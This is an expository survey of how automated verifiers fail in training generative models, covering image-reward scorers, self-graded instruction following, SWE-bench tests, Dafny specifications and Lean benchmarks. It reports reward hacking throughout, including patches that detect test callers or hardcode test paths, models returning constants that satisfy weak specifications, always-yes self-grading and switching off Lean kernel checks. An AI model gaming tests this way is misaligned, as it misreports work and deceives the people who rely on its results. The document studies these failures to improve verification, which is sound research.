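Training on the denoising score caused a different failure. The images became much more alike but matched their prompts about as well as before, so training a model on its own score doesn't always lead to capture.

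### Evidence that the shared scorer got worse

The larger fall with the shared scorer could just mean that the generator exploited it more thoroughly. To test whether the scorer itself had deteriorated, Chen and Pan prepared 300 prompts before training, each with one image that matched it and one that didn't. They then measured the scorer's AUC, which here is the probability that it ranks the matching image higher, with 0.5 equivalent to guessing.

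The frozen scorer stayed at 0.812 because neither its weights nor the images changed. The shared scorer fell to a median of 0.630 across five runs, which ended between 0.610 and 0.669. It did worst on images that nearly matched the prompt, with an AUC of 0.585. This is a serious weakness in training, because errors such as a van in place of a truck are near misses of this kind.

The researchers also calculated how much the self-awarded score rose relative to the panel's, measuring both changes in standard deviations of the original model's scores. The difference was between 4.85 and 6.51 in the five shared runs and between 1.93 and 2.99 in the five frozen ones. If sharing weights had no effect, the shared runs would have the five largest differences only once in 252 times.

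### How the frozen scorer fell behind

The frozen scorer's constant 0.812 is misleading because it was measured on images made before training. On the generator's current images, the scorer's rank correlation with the outside panel fell from 0.76 to 0.18 over the run. A fixed scorer always gets the same result on a fixed test, so developers can detect that it has fallen behind only by testing it on new outputs.

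Some of this fall may occur because training narrows the range of scores. If nearly every image gets a high score, the remaining differences are mostly noise, and the correlation drops even if the scorer could still recognise an obviously bad image. But GRPO rescales those differences, so the generator would still learn from the noise.

Chen and Pan then tried refreshing the scorer. They ran five consecutive rounds of 2,000 steps, and between rounds they retrained the scorer on the generator's current images, using labels from the scorer itself. Agreement with the panel recovered each time, then fell again. The recoveries also became weaker, with the peak falling from 0.50 after the first refresh to 0.19 after the fourth. (These are medians of three runs.)

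The scorer's own labels added no outside information, so if it accepted a van as a truck, retraining would only reinforce the mistake.

### A locked scorer with a few outside scores

Chen and Pan's repair has two parts. The first is to let the scorer change with the generator for 250 steps, then save a copy and use only that copy for scoring. Sharing weights had widened the gap between self-awarded and outside scores, and in a separate set of runs this method removed 89% of the increase. But the panel's score still fell by 0.54 standard units, about as much as with a scorer frozen from the start.

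The second part is to have the outside panel score a small share of the images during training. The table shows how the panel's average score changed, with and without the lock.

| Images scored by the panel | Locked scorer | Shared scorer |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.54 | −1.19 |
| 1 in 64 | −0.36 | −0.98 |
| 1 in 16 | −0.03 | −0.59 |
| 1 in 4 | +0.14 | −0.27 |

Outside scores helped with both shared and locked scorers, but they helped much more when the scorer was locked. Scoring 1 image in 16 with a locked scorer worked better than scoring 1 in 4 with a shared one.

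The full method also chooses which images to send to the panel. After the lock, it still scores each image with the current, unlocked scorer. If that score is well above the locked scorer's, the generator's updates have probably made the current scorer overrate the image. When these gaps are unusually large, the method sends the panel the three images with the largest gaps in the group of 12. To send the panel 1 image in 16 overall, it does this on about a quarter of the steps (1/4 × 3/12 = 1/16).

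The panel's scores replace the self-awarded scores for those three images. The method also uses them to correct the other nine:

corrected score = self-awarded score + b₀ + b₁ × gap

It estimates b₀ and b₁ from the images the panel has scored, giving more weight to recent ones. In practice b₁ was negative. If it were −0.5, that term would subtract one point for an image with a gap of 2.

Finally, the method scores each latent at four noise levels, including zero, and adds the scores. To score well, an image must still recognisably match the prompt when noise partly obscures it, which leaves fewer ways to exploit the scorer.

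| Training reward for Scale-RAE | GenEval | Seconds per step |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 49.5 | |
| Locked scorer alone | 44.9 | 2.5 |
| Panel on every image | 51.5 | 7.4 |
| Separate vision-language judge on every image | 56.0 | 10.4 |
| Locked scorer, panel on 1 image in 16 | 54.4 | 2.6 |
| The same, with four noise levels | 58.5 | 2.9 |
| The full method | 60.2 | 2.9 |

The four noise levels added 4.1 points, while choosing images carefully and correcting the rest added 1.7. The full method also beat the separate judge, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, in less than a third of the time per step. On a second unified model, Show-o2, the full method raised the GenEval score from 73.0 to 79.2, while training on the locked scorer alone lowered it to 69.4.

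More outside scoring sometimes lowered GenEval. Without the extra noise levels, it fell from 54.4 to 53.1 when the panel scored 1 image in 4 instead of 1 in 16. It was lower still when the panel scored every image and the self-awarded score was no longer used, even though the panel's score rose by 1.39. Preference models are weak at checking whether an image contains what was requested, so this looks like ordinary overoptimization of the panel.

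A KL penalty was a less successful alternative. Chen and Pan tried seven settings with five runs each, and no run made enough progress without a clear fall in the panel's score. The wrong images were ordinary for the original model, so a penalty on moving away from that model would do little to discourage them specifically. The test was somewhat unfair to the penalty, though, because it used a shared scorer, whereas the repair used a locked one, and because it measured progress by the rise in the self-awarded score, which is the score in doubt.

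### An outside panel that is also automatic

The same three preference models were used to define the capture, measure the staleness and provide the outside scores for the repair. They were independent of Scale-RAE's weights, but they can still be wrong. PickScore and HPSv2, for example, lose accuracy on images from newer generators. The fall from 0.76 to 0.18 therefore shows that the frozen scorer and the panel came to disagree, and errors in the panel's scores could explain part of it. The GenEval and DPG-Bench scores are also automatic, not human judgments.

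The best independent evidence is a small blind study in which three people compared pairs of images for 100 prompts. Excluding ties, they thought the original model's image matched the prompt better than the frozen-scorer version's in 68% of comparisons, and better than the shared-scorer version's in 74%. They saw no clear difference in rendering quality. These results support the finding that training had damaged the match with the prompt rather than general image quality.

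The same people preferred the full method to training on the separate judge 61% of the time, with a 95% interval from 52% to 70%. The study used images from only one training run per version. It compared finished models, so it doesn't show how quickly the frozen scorer's ratings diverged from human judgment during training.

### The same problem in text

Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026), in *Soft-SVeRL*, trained a language model to follow instructions by having it grade its own answers. Another model first turned each prompt into a checklist, with items such as "uses exactly three bullet points" and "mentions Paris". The model being trained then judged whether its answer met each item, and its reward depended on the share of items it marked as met.

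They measured real progress with IFEval, a benchmark whose requirements a program can check exactly. By step 400, accuracy had fallen from 73.9% to 55.1%, while the reward the model gave itself had risen. The researchers attribute this to what they call always-yes collapse, in which the model approves nearly every item whether or not the answer meets it. Good and bad answers then get the same reward, which leaves no signal for training.

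Here training optimised the model as both generator and scorer, using the scorer's own rewards. The model could therefore raise its reward directly by scoring more leniently, whereas in Scale-RAE the scorer could change only as a side effect.

Dash and colleagues also tried fixed scorers, which they compared after 200 steps.

| Fixed scorer | IFEval accuracy |
|---|---|
| No training | 73.9% |
| The initial model | 73.8% |
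| GPT-OSS-20B | 82.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 84.0% |
| Exact program checks | 87.2% |

Using the initial model as the scorer caused no visible harm but brought no improvement. Its scores may have added too little new information for a generator that started with the same abilities. The frozen scorer in Scale-RAE caused harm, but those runs were ten times as long, so we can't conclude that frozen scorers are safer for text.

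One remedy keeps the shared weights but has the model judge each checklist item several times, which makes the reward less noisy. The model is also trained as a scorer on examples with known labels, so that its standard for a correct answer doesn't depend entirely on its own judgments.

The method also trains on the generator's latest answers, labeled by the model's own votes, but only when the votes are fairly clear. With eight votes, six or more "yes" votes make a positive example and three or fewer make a negative one. The method leaves out answers with four or five. This is a form of self-refresh, but the examples with known labels give it an outside reference that Chen and Pan's version lacked.

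The last safeguard is a penalty on "yes" votes for answers that fail the checklist as a whole. If an answer meets only two of three items, the penalty also discourages the two correct "yes" votes. This may be why a weaker penalty gave higher accuracy (75.6%) than a stronger one (74.8%).

With the model's own recent answers and eight votes per item, accuracy reached 77.0%, a gain of about 3 points. A fixed outside scorer provided a much larger gain. These runs lasted only 100 steps, so they don't show whether the safeguards would still prevent a collapse by step 400.

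### Better generators make mistakes that are harder to catch

A fixed verifier can also fall behind because the generator improves. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 language models answer questions in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, then had each model judge all 15 models' answers without an answer key. When stronger generators wrote the answers, the verifiers rejected a much smaller share of the wrong ones and accepted only a slightly larger share of the right ones.

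Strong models' mistakes seem to be more convincing in themselves. They could also be harder to catch if strong models got only the hardest questions wrong and verifiers struggled with those questions too, but Zhou and colleagues found no consistent relationship between a question's difficulty and the share of wrong answers that verifiers rejected.

Gupta and Joshi's survey of verifier errors cites a fall from 0.68 to 0.17 in the share of wrong answers that a verifier rejects. Suppose, for example, that the weaker generator is right 40% of the time and the stronger one 80%, and that the verifier accepts 90% of the right answers from each.

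| | Weaker generator | Stronger generator |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted, per 1,000 outputs | 360 of 400 | 720 of 800 |
| Wrong answers accepted, per 1,000 outputs | 192 of 600 | 166 of 200 |
| Accuracy before filtering | 40% | 80% |
| Accuracy after filtering | 65% | 81% |
| Youden index | 0.58 | 0.07 |

The verifier is very useful for the weaker generator but almost useless for the stronger one. The training signal, which is proportional to J × p × (1 − p), would be about 12 times weaker for the stronger generator. If the verifier became slightly worse, J would drop below zero and training would start to favour wrong answers.

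Zhou and colleagues compared different models, not one model at different stages of training, so a generator may not show the same pattern as it trains. Iyengar's results for code, described earlier, agree with theirs but have the same limitation.

Replacing the verifier with a stronger one doesn't always help. When the generator was strong and the questions were very easy or very hard, GPT-4o improved the results no more than the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B did. It helped more only on questions of medium difficulty.

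### How a fixed benchmark drifts

GenEval has a similar problem as a benchmark. Its detector and rules have not changed since 2023, while generators have improved. In the *EPIC* work mentioned earlier, GPT-5.5 overturned most of the rejections it re-examined.

The detector may well be less accurate on newer styles of image, but it doesn't need to be for the benchmark to drift. Suppose that GenEval always accepts 85% of correct images and 20% of incorrect ones. If a share p of a generator's images are correct, its GenEval score will be

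score = 0.85p + 0.20(1 − p)

| | Older generator | Newer generator |
|---|---|---|
| Images that are really correct | 55% | 95% |
| GenEval score | 56% | 82% |
| Verdicts that match the truth | 83% | 85% |
| Rejected images that are really correct | 19% | 78% |

For the older generator, the two kinds of error nearly cancel out, so the score is almost exactly right. For the newer one, the score is 13 points too low, even though the verdicts on individual images are slightly more accurate overall. Most of the newer generator's rejected images are correct, because it makes few bad ones.

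Rejections that developers could once have treated as roughly correct are therefore now more likely to be wrong. Training on such a benchmark would also teach the generator to make images that the detector scores highly, perhaps by keeping objects well apart and easy to count. And two excellent generators might differ in score mainly because the detector handles one generator's style better.

This matters less for the comparisons on Scale-RAE, which scored between 45 and 60 on GenEval, than it would for a leading generator. It could still affect the size of the gains for Show-o2, which started at 73.

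### Adapting a scorer without new labels

People could label new outputs as the generator changes, but this is slow and expensive. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (Wu and Choudhury, 2025) introduces DIAL, a cheaper method that adapts a scorer using old human labels and new, unlabelled outputs.

DIAL trains the scorer to keep predicting the old human choices while making its internal features for new outputs resemble those for old ones. A second small network, the critic, estimates the distance between the two sets of features, which training then reduces. If the features of good new answers end up close to those of good old answers, the scorer can apply what it learned from the old labels to the new answers.

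The researchers tried this while training Gemma 2B, a small language model, on 227 prompts that it should either answer or refuse. Some only sound dangerous, such as a question about how to "kill" a Python process. After each pass through the prompts, the researchers adapted the scorer to the model's latest responses. The model improved faster than with a fixed scorer and did better on a held-out set. The test was small, with three runs per method, and another language model judged whether each response was an answer or a refusal.

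Wu and Choudhury's other experiments give a better idea of what new labels would add. They trained a scorer on one kind of text, tested it on another, and compared DIAL with a scorer trained on labels for the second kind.

| Change in the text | Measure | Old labels only | DIAL | New labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to Korean, Thai or Chinese | Accuracy | 62% | 66% | 66% |
| Formal to informal writing | Accuracy | 67% | 70% | 73% |
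| Short arguments to whole essays | Rank correlation with human scores | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.86 |

DIAL did as well as new labels when only the language changed. It fell far behind when the task changed, since judging an essay involves qualities that a short fragment doesn't have.

A generator can change in both ways as it improves. If its pictures only become sharper, the old labels may still apply once the scorer has adjusted. If it starts to make a new kind of mistake, such as reflections that don't match the room, the old labels contain no examples of it. DIAL might make matters worse by matching the features of the faulty pictures to those of good old ones. Wu and Choudhury acknowledge that their method can align the two sets without carrying over the right idea of quality.

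### Freezing, refreshing and relabelling

The Qwen team argues that verifiers have to change along with the generator, but these experiments suggest that where the new information comes from matters more than whether the verifier changes.

| Approach | Can the generator's updates alter the scorer? | Does it keep up with new outputs? | New information about quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share weights | Yes | It changes, but may get worse | None |
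| Freeze | No | No | None |
| Refresh on its own labels | Not between refreshes | Briefly, and less each time | None |
| Adapt to unlabelled outputs | Not if it is a separate model | When the old labels still apply | None |
| Add scores from another model | Not if the scorer is locked | As far as the other model does | What the other model knows |
| Refresh with new human labels | Not between refreshes | Until the generator moves on again | What people can see |

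Freezing the scorer is the sensible default for a short run because it is simple and rules out one of the two problems. A longer run needs outside judgments. Another model can supply many of them cheaply, but it too can become outdated, or it can share the generator's mistakes.

None of these experiments refreshed a scorer with new human labels during training, so the case for doing so rests on indirect evidence: the weak results of self-refresh, the benefit of outside scores, and the large advantage of new labels on the essays. We can reasonably expect human labels to work better than a scorer's own, but we don't know how often people would need to provide them.

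When to retrain a scorer probably depends on how much the generator's outputs have changed, not on the number of training steps. Developers could have people judge a few of the latest outputs at regular intervals, and collect more labels when the scorer's agreement with those judgments drops. The old labels should stay in the training set, because a scorer trained only on recent outputs could stop detecting faults that no longer appear in them, and the generator could then start producing those faults again.

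Refreshing the scorer also changes its scale, so if the average score drops from 7.1 to 6.8 afterward, the generator hasn't necessarily become worse. To measure progress, developers would have to score the old and new outputs with the same version of the scorer, or have people compare them directly.

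## How tests and proof checkers verify code, and how often they are wrong

We can check code in two ways that don't work for pictures or recordings. A test suite runs the program on chosen inputs and compares the results with the expected ones. A proof checker checks a mathematical argument that the program behaves as specified on every possible input. Neither has weights that training could change, and both normally return the same result for the same program. Most of their mistakes happen because someone tested or specified the wrong thing.

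### From a bug report to a verdict

SWE-bench, a widely used coding benchmark, builds its tasks from bug reports, or issues, that developers have already resolved in 12 open-source Python projects. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how the marking works. In outline, the steps are:

1. Restore the project to its state before the fix. Give the model the issue and the code, but not the tests.
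2. Apply the model's patch, which is a set of changes to the project's files.
3. Run the tests that failed before the developers' fix and passed after it.
4. Run the regression tests, which passed both before and after the fix, to check that the patch hasn't broken anything else.
5. Return a pass if every test in both groups passes, and a fail otherwise.

These steps don't use the developers' own fix, called the gold patch, so a model can solve the problem in its own way. But the verdict is only as good as the tests, which the developers wrote to check one particular change. A pass also doesn't mean the project's maintainers would accept the patch.

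### A wrong program that passes three tests

Here is a short Python function that should report whether a year is a leap year:

```python
def is_leap_year(year):
    return year % 4 == 0
```

A leap-year function that returns true for every year divisible by 4 is sometimes wrong, because a year ending in 00 is a leap year only if it is also divisible by 400.

| Test | Correct answer | Function's answer | Result |
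|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | True | True | Pass |
| 2023 | False | False | Pass |
| 2000 | True | True | Pass |
| 1900 | False | True | Fail |

With only the first three tests, this function would get the same reward as a correct one. The test for 2000 doesn't check the exception, even though 2000 is a century year, because the simple rule gives the right answer for that year.

Adding random tests is an inefficient way to find this bug, because the function is wrong for only 3 years in every 400. A hundred randomly chosen years would miss it 47% of the time, while someone who knows the calendar could catch it with one test.

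### Three tests or a hundred

MBPP, a collection of short Python problems, has an average of 3.1 tests per problem. The EvalPlus project generated more tests for the same problems, and the average in its version, MBPP+, is 105.4. Zhang drew 16 programs per problem from a small language model and ran both sets of tests on them. Of the programs that passed the MBPP tests, 15.3% failed the extra ones, or 13.7% after Zhang excluded known artefacts. The weak tests were concentrated in certain problems. Of 216 problems analysed, 143 had no sampled program that passed the MBPP tests but failed the extra ones.

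The extra tests make mistakes too. Zhang examined 2,821 programs from a later training run that had passed the MBPP tests but failed the extra ones, and could confirm only 47.6% as really wrong. In many of the other cases, the extra tests rejected correct code, used inputs that the problem had ruled out, expected a convention that the problem didn't state, or ran into time or memory limits. Zhang's estimate started at 68.8% and fell as the audit found more of these cases. For two other small models, the shares of really wrong programs were 45.4% and 62.8%.

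When a small test suite and a large one disagree about a program, one of them is wrong. For the main model in this study, the error was about equally likely to be in either suite, so such a disagreement is weak evidence about whether any single program is correct.

HumanEval has similar problems. Gupta and Joshi report that EvalPlus expanded its tests 80-fold, and that the largest drop in models' pass rates ranged from 19.3% to 28.9%, depending on how many attempts each model had. They also report that 11% of HumanEval's reference solutions, which the tests treated as correct, contained errors.

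### Searching for wrong patches that pass

Extra tests reveal mistakes that models happen to make, but researchers can also try to fool a task's tests on purpose. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) had language models attack 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that software engineers had selected for quality. The attacking model saw the issue, the tests that the fix had to pass, and the first 30 lines of the gold patch. It then wrote up to three patches meant to pass the tests without solving the problem.

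A patch that passes may be correct, so Rajan compared each one with the gold patch. The first check was whether the two were identical apart from spacing and comments. Another model then wrote a short program that ran both patches on 6 to 12 inputs and compared the results. The model also labelled the inputs that came from the issue, since a difference there is more likely to matter.

| Attacker | Tasks that accepted a patch behaving differently from the gold patch | Tasks where the difference appeared on an input from the issue |
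|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 (average of three runs) | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, not shown the gold patch (average of three runs) | 32.0% | 10.2% |

One accepted patch checked which function had called it and skipped the real fix when the caller was either of two test functions. Another patch set certain security options only for the exact file names in the test.

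Claude Sonnet 4 seemed to have fooled the tests on 14 tasks, but three of those had passed only with the gold fix itself. Without the comparison with the gold patch, the rate would have been 28.6%. When Claude Sonnet 5.5 couldn't see the gold patch, 28 of its 91 passing "exploits" turned out to be the gold fix. The model may have remembered the fix from its training data, or the correct repair may have been the shortest way to pass.

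Two good patches can also differ on a case that the issue never mentions, so different behavior doesn't always mean a patch is wrong. A person read the passing patches from Claude Sonnet 4 and found clear cheating on 8 of the 49 tasks (16.3%), but nobody read those from Claude Sonnet 5.5.

With only 49 tasks, the 95% interval around 22.4% would run from about 13% to 36% even if the tasks had been chosen at random. They were instead the first tasks in the dataset, all from two of its 12 projects. The rates also depend on the attacker's skill, and a model in training wouldn't normally see part of the answer. These rates are best read as the share of tasks with a weakness that a particular attacker could find, which can be much higher than the share of ordinary passing patches that are wrong.

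### Wrong fixes in training data

Rajan also measured how many wrong patches had passed the tests when nobody had asked for wrong patches. The coding agent SWE-agent-LM-32B was trained on 5,016 recorded attempts (trajectories) at fixing bugs that researchers had inserted into working code. Each was included because its patch had passed the tests. Rajan ran 873 of these patches alongside the reference fixes.

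| Finding | Trajectories | Share of 873 |
|---|---|---|
| Different result on at least one input | 530 | 60.7% |
| Different result on an input described in the issue | 169 | 19.4% |
| Judged to be a wrong fix | 60 | 6.9% |

The reviewer was another language model, Claude Opus 5.5, which was given the issue, both patches and the results. It classified 91 of the 169 differences as harmless, such as changes in the order or format of the output, and left 18 undecided. In 15 of the harmless cases, the agent's patch followed the issue more closely than the reference fix did.

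A second model agreed that 56 of the 60 fixes were wrong and judged 32 others wrong as well. The rate is 6.4% if both reviews have to agree and 10.5% if either is enough. No person labelled any of these cases. Models from one family wrote the inputs and carried out every review, so they could make the same mistakes. The inputs could also fail to reveal a difference, which would make the true rate higher.

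Some of the wrong fixes were blatant. One contained a special case for the exact path the test used, and another recognised the test's random numbers and returned answers from a table. Others looked more like ordinary mistakes, such as one where part of a login system no longer required a secure connection.

The same approach gave lower rates for two other training datasets, 5.4% of 485 patches in R2E-Gym and 2.3% of 384 in Open-SWE-Traces. The methods weren't identical, so test quality may not explain all of the differences.

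Results on public leaderboards help show the difference between the errors tests could make and the errors they do make. On the benchmark DeepSWE, Rajan found an exploit for 9 of 112 tasks (8%), but the reviewing models judged only 12 of 1,344 passing patches from five leading models to be wrong (0.9%). Another audit, TestJack, rejected 43.5% of the passing DeepSWE attempts it examined. TestJack used different attempts and rejected any patch that failed a newly generated test that the reference fix passed. Rajan also required three model reviews to call the patch wrong. The large difference between the two audits' results suggests that the rule for counting an error can matter as much as the tests.

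Repairing a benchmark reduces these weaknesses but doesn't remove them. The maintainers of SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified, spent 404 engineer-hours repairing or retiring 480 of its 731 tasks. Rajan then attacked 100 tasks from the new version and still found exploits for 23. One accepted patch was supposed to rewrite database queries but was only a table of the 16 queries in the tests.

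### Tests that reject correct code

Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI audited 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that its model o3 hadn't consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every problem they reported. OpenAI found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks.

- In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests required details of the implementation that the issue didn't mention. One task asked for a diagram tool to read Python's type hints. Its tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, because the developers had given their own function that name. A correct patch that used any other name would fail before the tests had even started.
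- In 18.8%, the tests checked for extra features. The developers of a mathematics library had fixed three bugs in one change, but the task described only one of them. Models often fixed that bug correctly and then failed the tests for the other two.
- The other 5.1% had various other faults.

The 59.4% applies only to the tasks OpenAI audited, which it chose because a strong model found them difficult. Such a group naturally contains a higher share of impossible tasks than the whole benchmark. The 82 faulty tasks make up 16.4% of the full set of 500, and the true share could be higher because OpenAI didn't audit the rest. *The Verification Horizon* reports the same pattern in other data, where tasks that the Qwen team's model never solved were much more likely to have unclear instructions or tests that didn't match the instructions.

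These faults had also survived an earlier human review. To create SWE-bench Verified, three experts had examined each of 1,699 tasks to remove unfair tests and unclear descriptions. Reviewers cannot easily tell from a test alone whether it would reject a correct solution that nobody has written yet.

Models nevertheless pass some of these unfair tests. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had considered almost impossible. One required a parameter called `edit_only`, which wasn't clearly specified in the issue. The model's written reasoning mentioned that a later version of the software had introduced a parameter with that name. Passing such a task is partly a sign that the model was trained on the project's history.

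OpenAI then recommended SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing its 731 public tasks in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automatic filter first flagged 286 tasks. AI agents investigated these, and a researcher made the final decision, confirming that 200 were broken, or 27.4% of the public tasks. Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task in a separate check, which found 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

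Some of these faults could cause false positives, because the tests checked so little of the requested feature that an incomplete fix could pass. The engineers called this the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agents' review.

The best scores on the benchmark also show that models can pass some of the broken tasks. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that solved every sound task and none of the broken ones would score 70%. The best model scored 80.3%, so it must have passed at least about a third of the broken tasks. Weak tests could explain some of those passes, and models may have guessed or remembered the unstated requirements in others.

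### Repairing a test suite

When an exploit passes a test suite, a new test added to catch it may also reject correct code. Rajan had Claude Sonnet 4 write such tests and first ran each one on the gold patch, which is the developers' own fix. The gold patch failed 65 of the 105 tests that gave a clear result (61.9%). The faults in these tests included importing code from the wrong place and expecting the opposite of the documented behavior.

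Rajan also had a language model judge whether each new test would block its exploit. It judged that 92 would, and Rajan was able to check 61 of these judgments by running the tests.

| What happened when Rajan ran the test | Tests |
|---|---|
| Passed on the gold patch and failed on the exploit, as intended | 31 |
| Failed on the gold patch | 14 |
| Passed on both, so it blocked nothing | 16 |

In the version of the experiment without an initial check on the gold patch, the judge marked seven of eight exploitable tasks as repaired, but running the tests confirmed only one repair.

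Running the tests and keeping only those that worked gave much better results. For the agent's training data described earlier, Rajan then identified 324 wrong fixes and obtained a working test for 290 of them. Each of these tests passes on the reference fix and fails on the wrong one.

This check, like the earlier one on broken and repaired software, covers only two programs, here the gold patch and the exploit. Suppose a new test requires a function to have the same name as in the gold patch. The gold patch passes and an exploit that lacks the function fails, so the test looks like a successful repair, but it would also reject correct patches that use another name. Developers would need several correct solutions written in different ways to detect this problem.

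The software that runs the tests can also fail. When parts of a patch didn't fit the project, one of Rajan's scripts silently dropped them and tested the program with only the rest applied, so the verdict didn't apply to the full patch. Rajan changed the script to stop with an error unless the whole patch applies.

### What a proof checker certifies

A proof avoids the main weakness of testing because it covers every input instead of a sample. It requires a specification, which states precisely what the program must do. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (Tan, 2026) describes two kinds of tool. In Dafny, a programming language, the specification is part of the program. Lines beginning with `requires` state what must be true of the input, and lines beginning with `ensures` state what must be true of the result. An automatic solver then tries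 to prove that every input meeting the `requires` conditions gives a result meeting the `ensures` conditions. In Lean, a person or a model writes the proof, and a small program called the kernel checks every step.

If the specification contains the full calendar rule, the faulty leap-year function cannot be proved correct, because it wrongly treats 1900 as a leap year. But if the specification requires the result to be true exactly when the year is divisible by 4, the same function can be proved correct. The checker guarantees that the program matches the specification, but it cannot check whether the specification matches what its writer intended.

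Sorting a list of numbers is a good example of how easily a specification can leave something out. The natural first attempt is to require that no number in the result is larger than a later one:

```dafny
method Sort(a: seq<int>) returns (b: seq<int>)
  ensures forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |b| ==> b[i] <= b[j]
{
  b := [];
}
```

This program ignores its input and returns an empty list, yet it meets the specification because an empty list contains no two numbers in the wrong order. The next table shows how incorrect programs could meet some stronger specifications when the input is [3, 1, 2, 1].

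| The result must be | Wrong result that still qualifies |
|---|---|
| In order | [] |
| In order and as long as the input | [0, 0, 0, 0] |
| In order, as long as the input, and made up of the same values | [1, 2, 3, 3] |
| In order, with each value appearing as often as in the input | None |

The third specification allows the program to drop one of the 1s and repeat the 3, though it looks complete. Only the fourth makes [1, 1, 2, 3] the single possible answer.

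Even the fourth would be incomplete for a list of people sorted by age, because it doesn't determine the order of two people of the same age. It also doesn't limit how long the program takes. Whether these omissions matter depends on what the program is for.

### Training a model against weak specifications

A model trained on specifications like these can find the gaps by itself. Tan used reinforcement learning to train a 7-billion-parameter language model to write Dafny programs. The reward came from the Dafny tools, with partial credit for programs that compiled but couldn't be proved correct. On held-out problems, the average reward rose from 2.2% to 58.1% of the maximum.

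The programs were less impressive. Tan examined the model's answers to five held-out problems during training and found that it earned easy rewards in two main ways. In one problem, about packing cowbells, the specification required only that the answer not be negative, and the model returned 0 every time. In another, about the area of a farm, the specification contained a helper function that calculated the answer, and the model called it.

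The first answer is wrong, but the specification was too weak to reject it. The second is correct, but the model didn't have to work anything out to produce it. A verifier that judges finished programs would be right to accept the farm program, but that verdict is almost useless for teaching a model to solve problems. With only five problems examined, we can't tell how much of the 58.1% came from such shortcuts.

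Tan then had Claude Opus 4.5 grade a larger collection of 2,334 problems on how well the specification matched the intended task, how much of the answer it gave away, and how difficult the problem was. A filter based on these grades kept 1,149 problems. It removed some of the others for being too easy, so we can't conclude that half of the specifications were faulty.

A new training run on the filtered problems started with an average reward of 0.3%, peaked at 24.7% and ended at 9.7%. Tan then trained a larger, 30-billion-parameter model that could read Dafny's error messages and try up to four times. The share of held-out problems for which it produced a verified program rose from 5.4% to 31.1%. The thesis's abstract gives the improvement as 9.7% to 31.1%, but the 9.7% comes from the smaller model with a single attempt. Training therefore improved the larger model slightly more than the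 abstract suggests, and comparing the two runs mixes the effects of model size, extra attempts and feedback.

The filter relied on a language model to read each specification, and it allowed a small amount of leakage, so some of the remaining problems may still have easy answers.

### Errors in formal mathematics

Benchmarks for mathematical proof have similar faults, even though Lean checks every solution. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) examined five of them: miniF2F, ProofNet, FormalMath, CombiBench and ProverBench. A person or a model translated each problem from ordinary mathematical text into Lean. Lean's kernel can check a proof of the translated statement, but it can't check whether that statement matches the original problem.

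Automatic checks on 13 versions of the benchmarks produced 4,833 findings. For 398 of these, a machine-checkable argument showed that the problem was impossible to prove or trivially true. The rest were warnings of possible errors.

Neither number is an error rate, because several of the 13 versions contain the same problems and a single statement can set off more than one check. ProverBench accounts for 208 of the 398 proven defects, and nearly all of those involve axioms in its files. Lean accepts axioms without proof, so a model could "prove" a result by citing an axiom that asserts it.

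Many of the warnings concern Lean's arithmetic, which differs from what most people expect. Lean's natural numbers start at 0, so 2 − 3 equals 0. Dividing by zero also gives 0 instead of an error. A problem translated into Lean might therefore contain a claim that looks right to a mathematician but can't be proved. For example, the claim that (n − 5) + 5 = n for every natural number n is false in Lean when n is 3, because 3 − 5 is 0 and adding 5 gives 5.

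Contradictory assumptions make any conclusion provable. For example, if a theorem assumes that a number is both even and odd, it follows that the number is 7. An earlier version of a CombiBench problem had assumptions that could never all be true, so a model could prove it without doing any of the intended mathematics.

Sometimes the original text is wrong. One ProverBench problem swaps two variables in the solution of an equation, so even a faithful translation would be false.

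Ammanamanchi and colleagues tested how much such errors matter by correcting 20 of the impossible problems. Two proving models had solved none of the originals, but after the corrections one solved three and the other solved two. On ProofNet, repairing statements that had been too weak lowered the models' scores. These two effects can partly cancel out in a benchmark's total score, so a plausible total doesn't mean that the individual problems are sound.

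They also describe a famous case outside these benchmarks, in which the AI system Aristotle appeared to solve an open problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Lean version of the problem was weaker than what Erdős had intended, and nobody noticed until the system found a trivial proof.

The checking process can fail too, although this is rarer. In versions of Lean before 4.20.0, a bug made one command report success without producing a theorem that the kernel had checked in the normal way. At least three proofs claimed for the model DeepSeek-Prover-V2 depended on this bug. Rajan found a task in another benchmark, Terminal-Bench 4.1, that accepted a Lean proof after an attacker had switched off part of the kernel's checking. The kernel's guarantee holds only if the surrounding software confirms that the kernel has fully checked the proof.

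### Checking the specification

One remedy is to have a language model compare each formal statement with the original text. Ammanamanchi and colleagues tried this on 92 problems, asking about six kinds of error for each. GPT-5.2 found 91% of the errors, but only 24% of its warnings were correct, so a person would have to reject about three false alarms for every real error. The researchers recommend using such models to decide what experts should check first and leaving the final decision to people.

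Some faults are easier to find by running a check. To detect contradictory assumptions, *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) describes a check that replaces the theorem's conclusion with a meaningless placeholder and tests whether the proof still works. If it does, the proof never depended on the conclusion, most likely because the assumptions contradict each other. The check was motivated by a theorem about a class of functions called Fresnel integrals. A reviewer had translated the Lean statement back into ordinary mathematics and judged it faithful, but a later look at the proof showed that two of the theorem's assumptions couldn't both be true.

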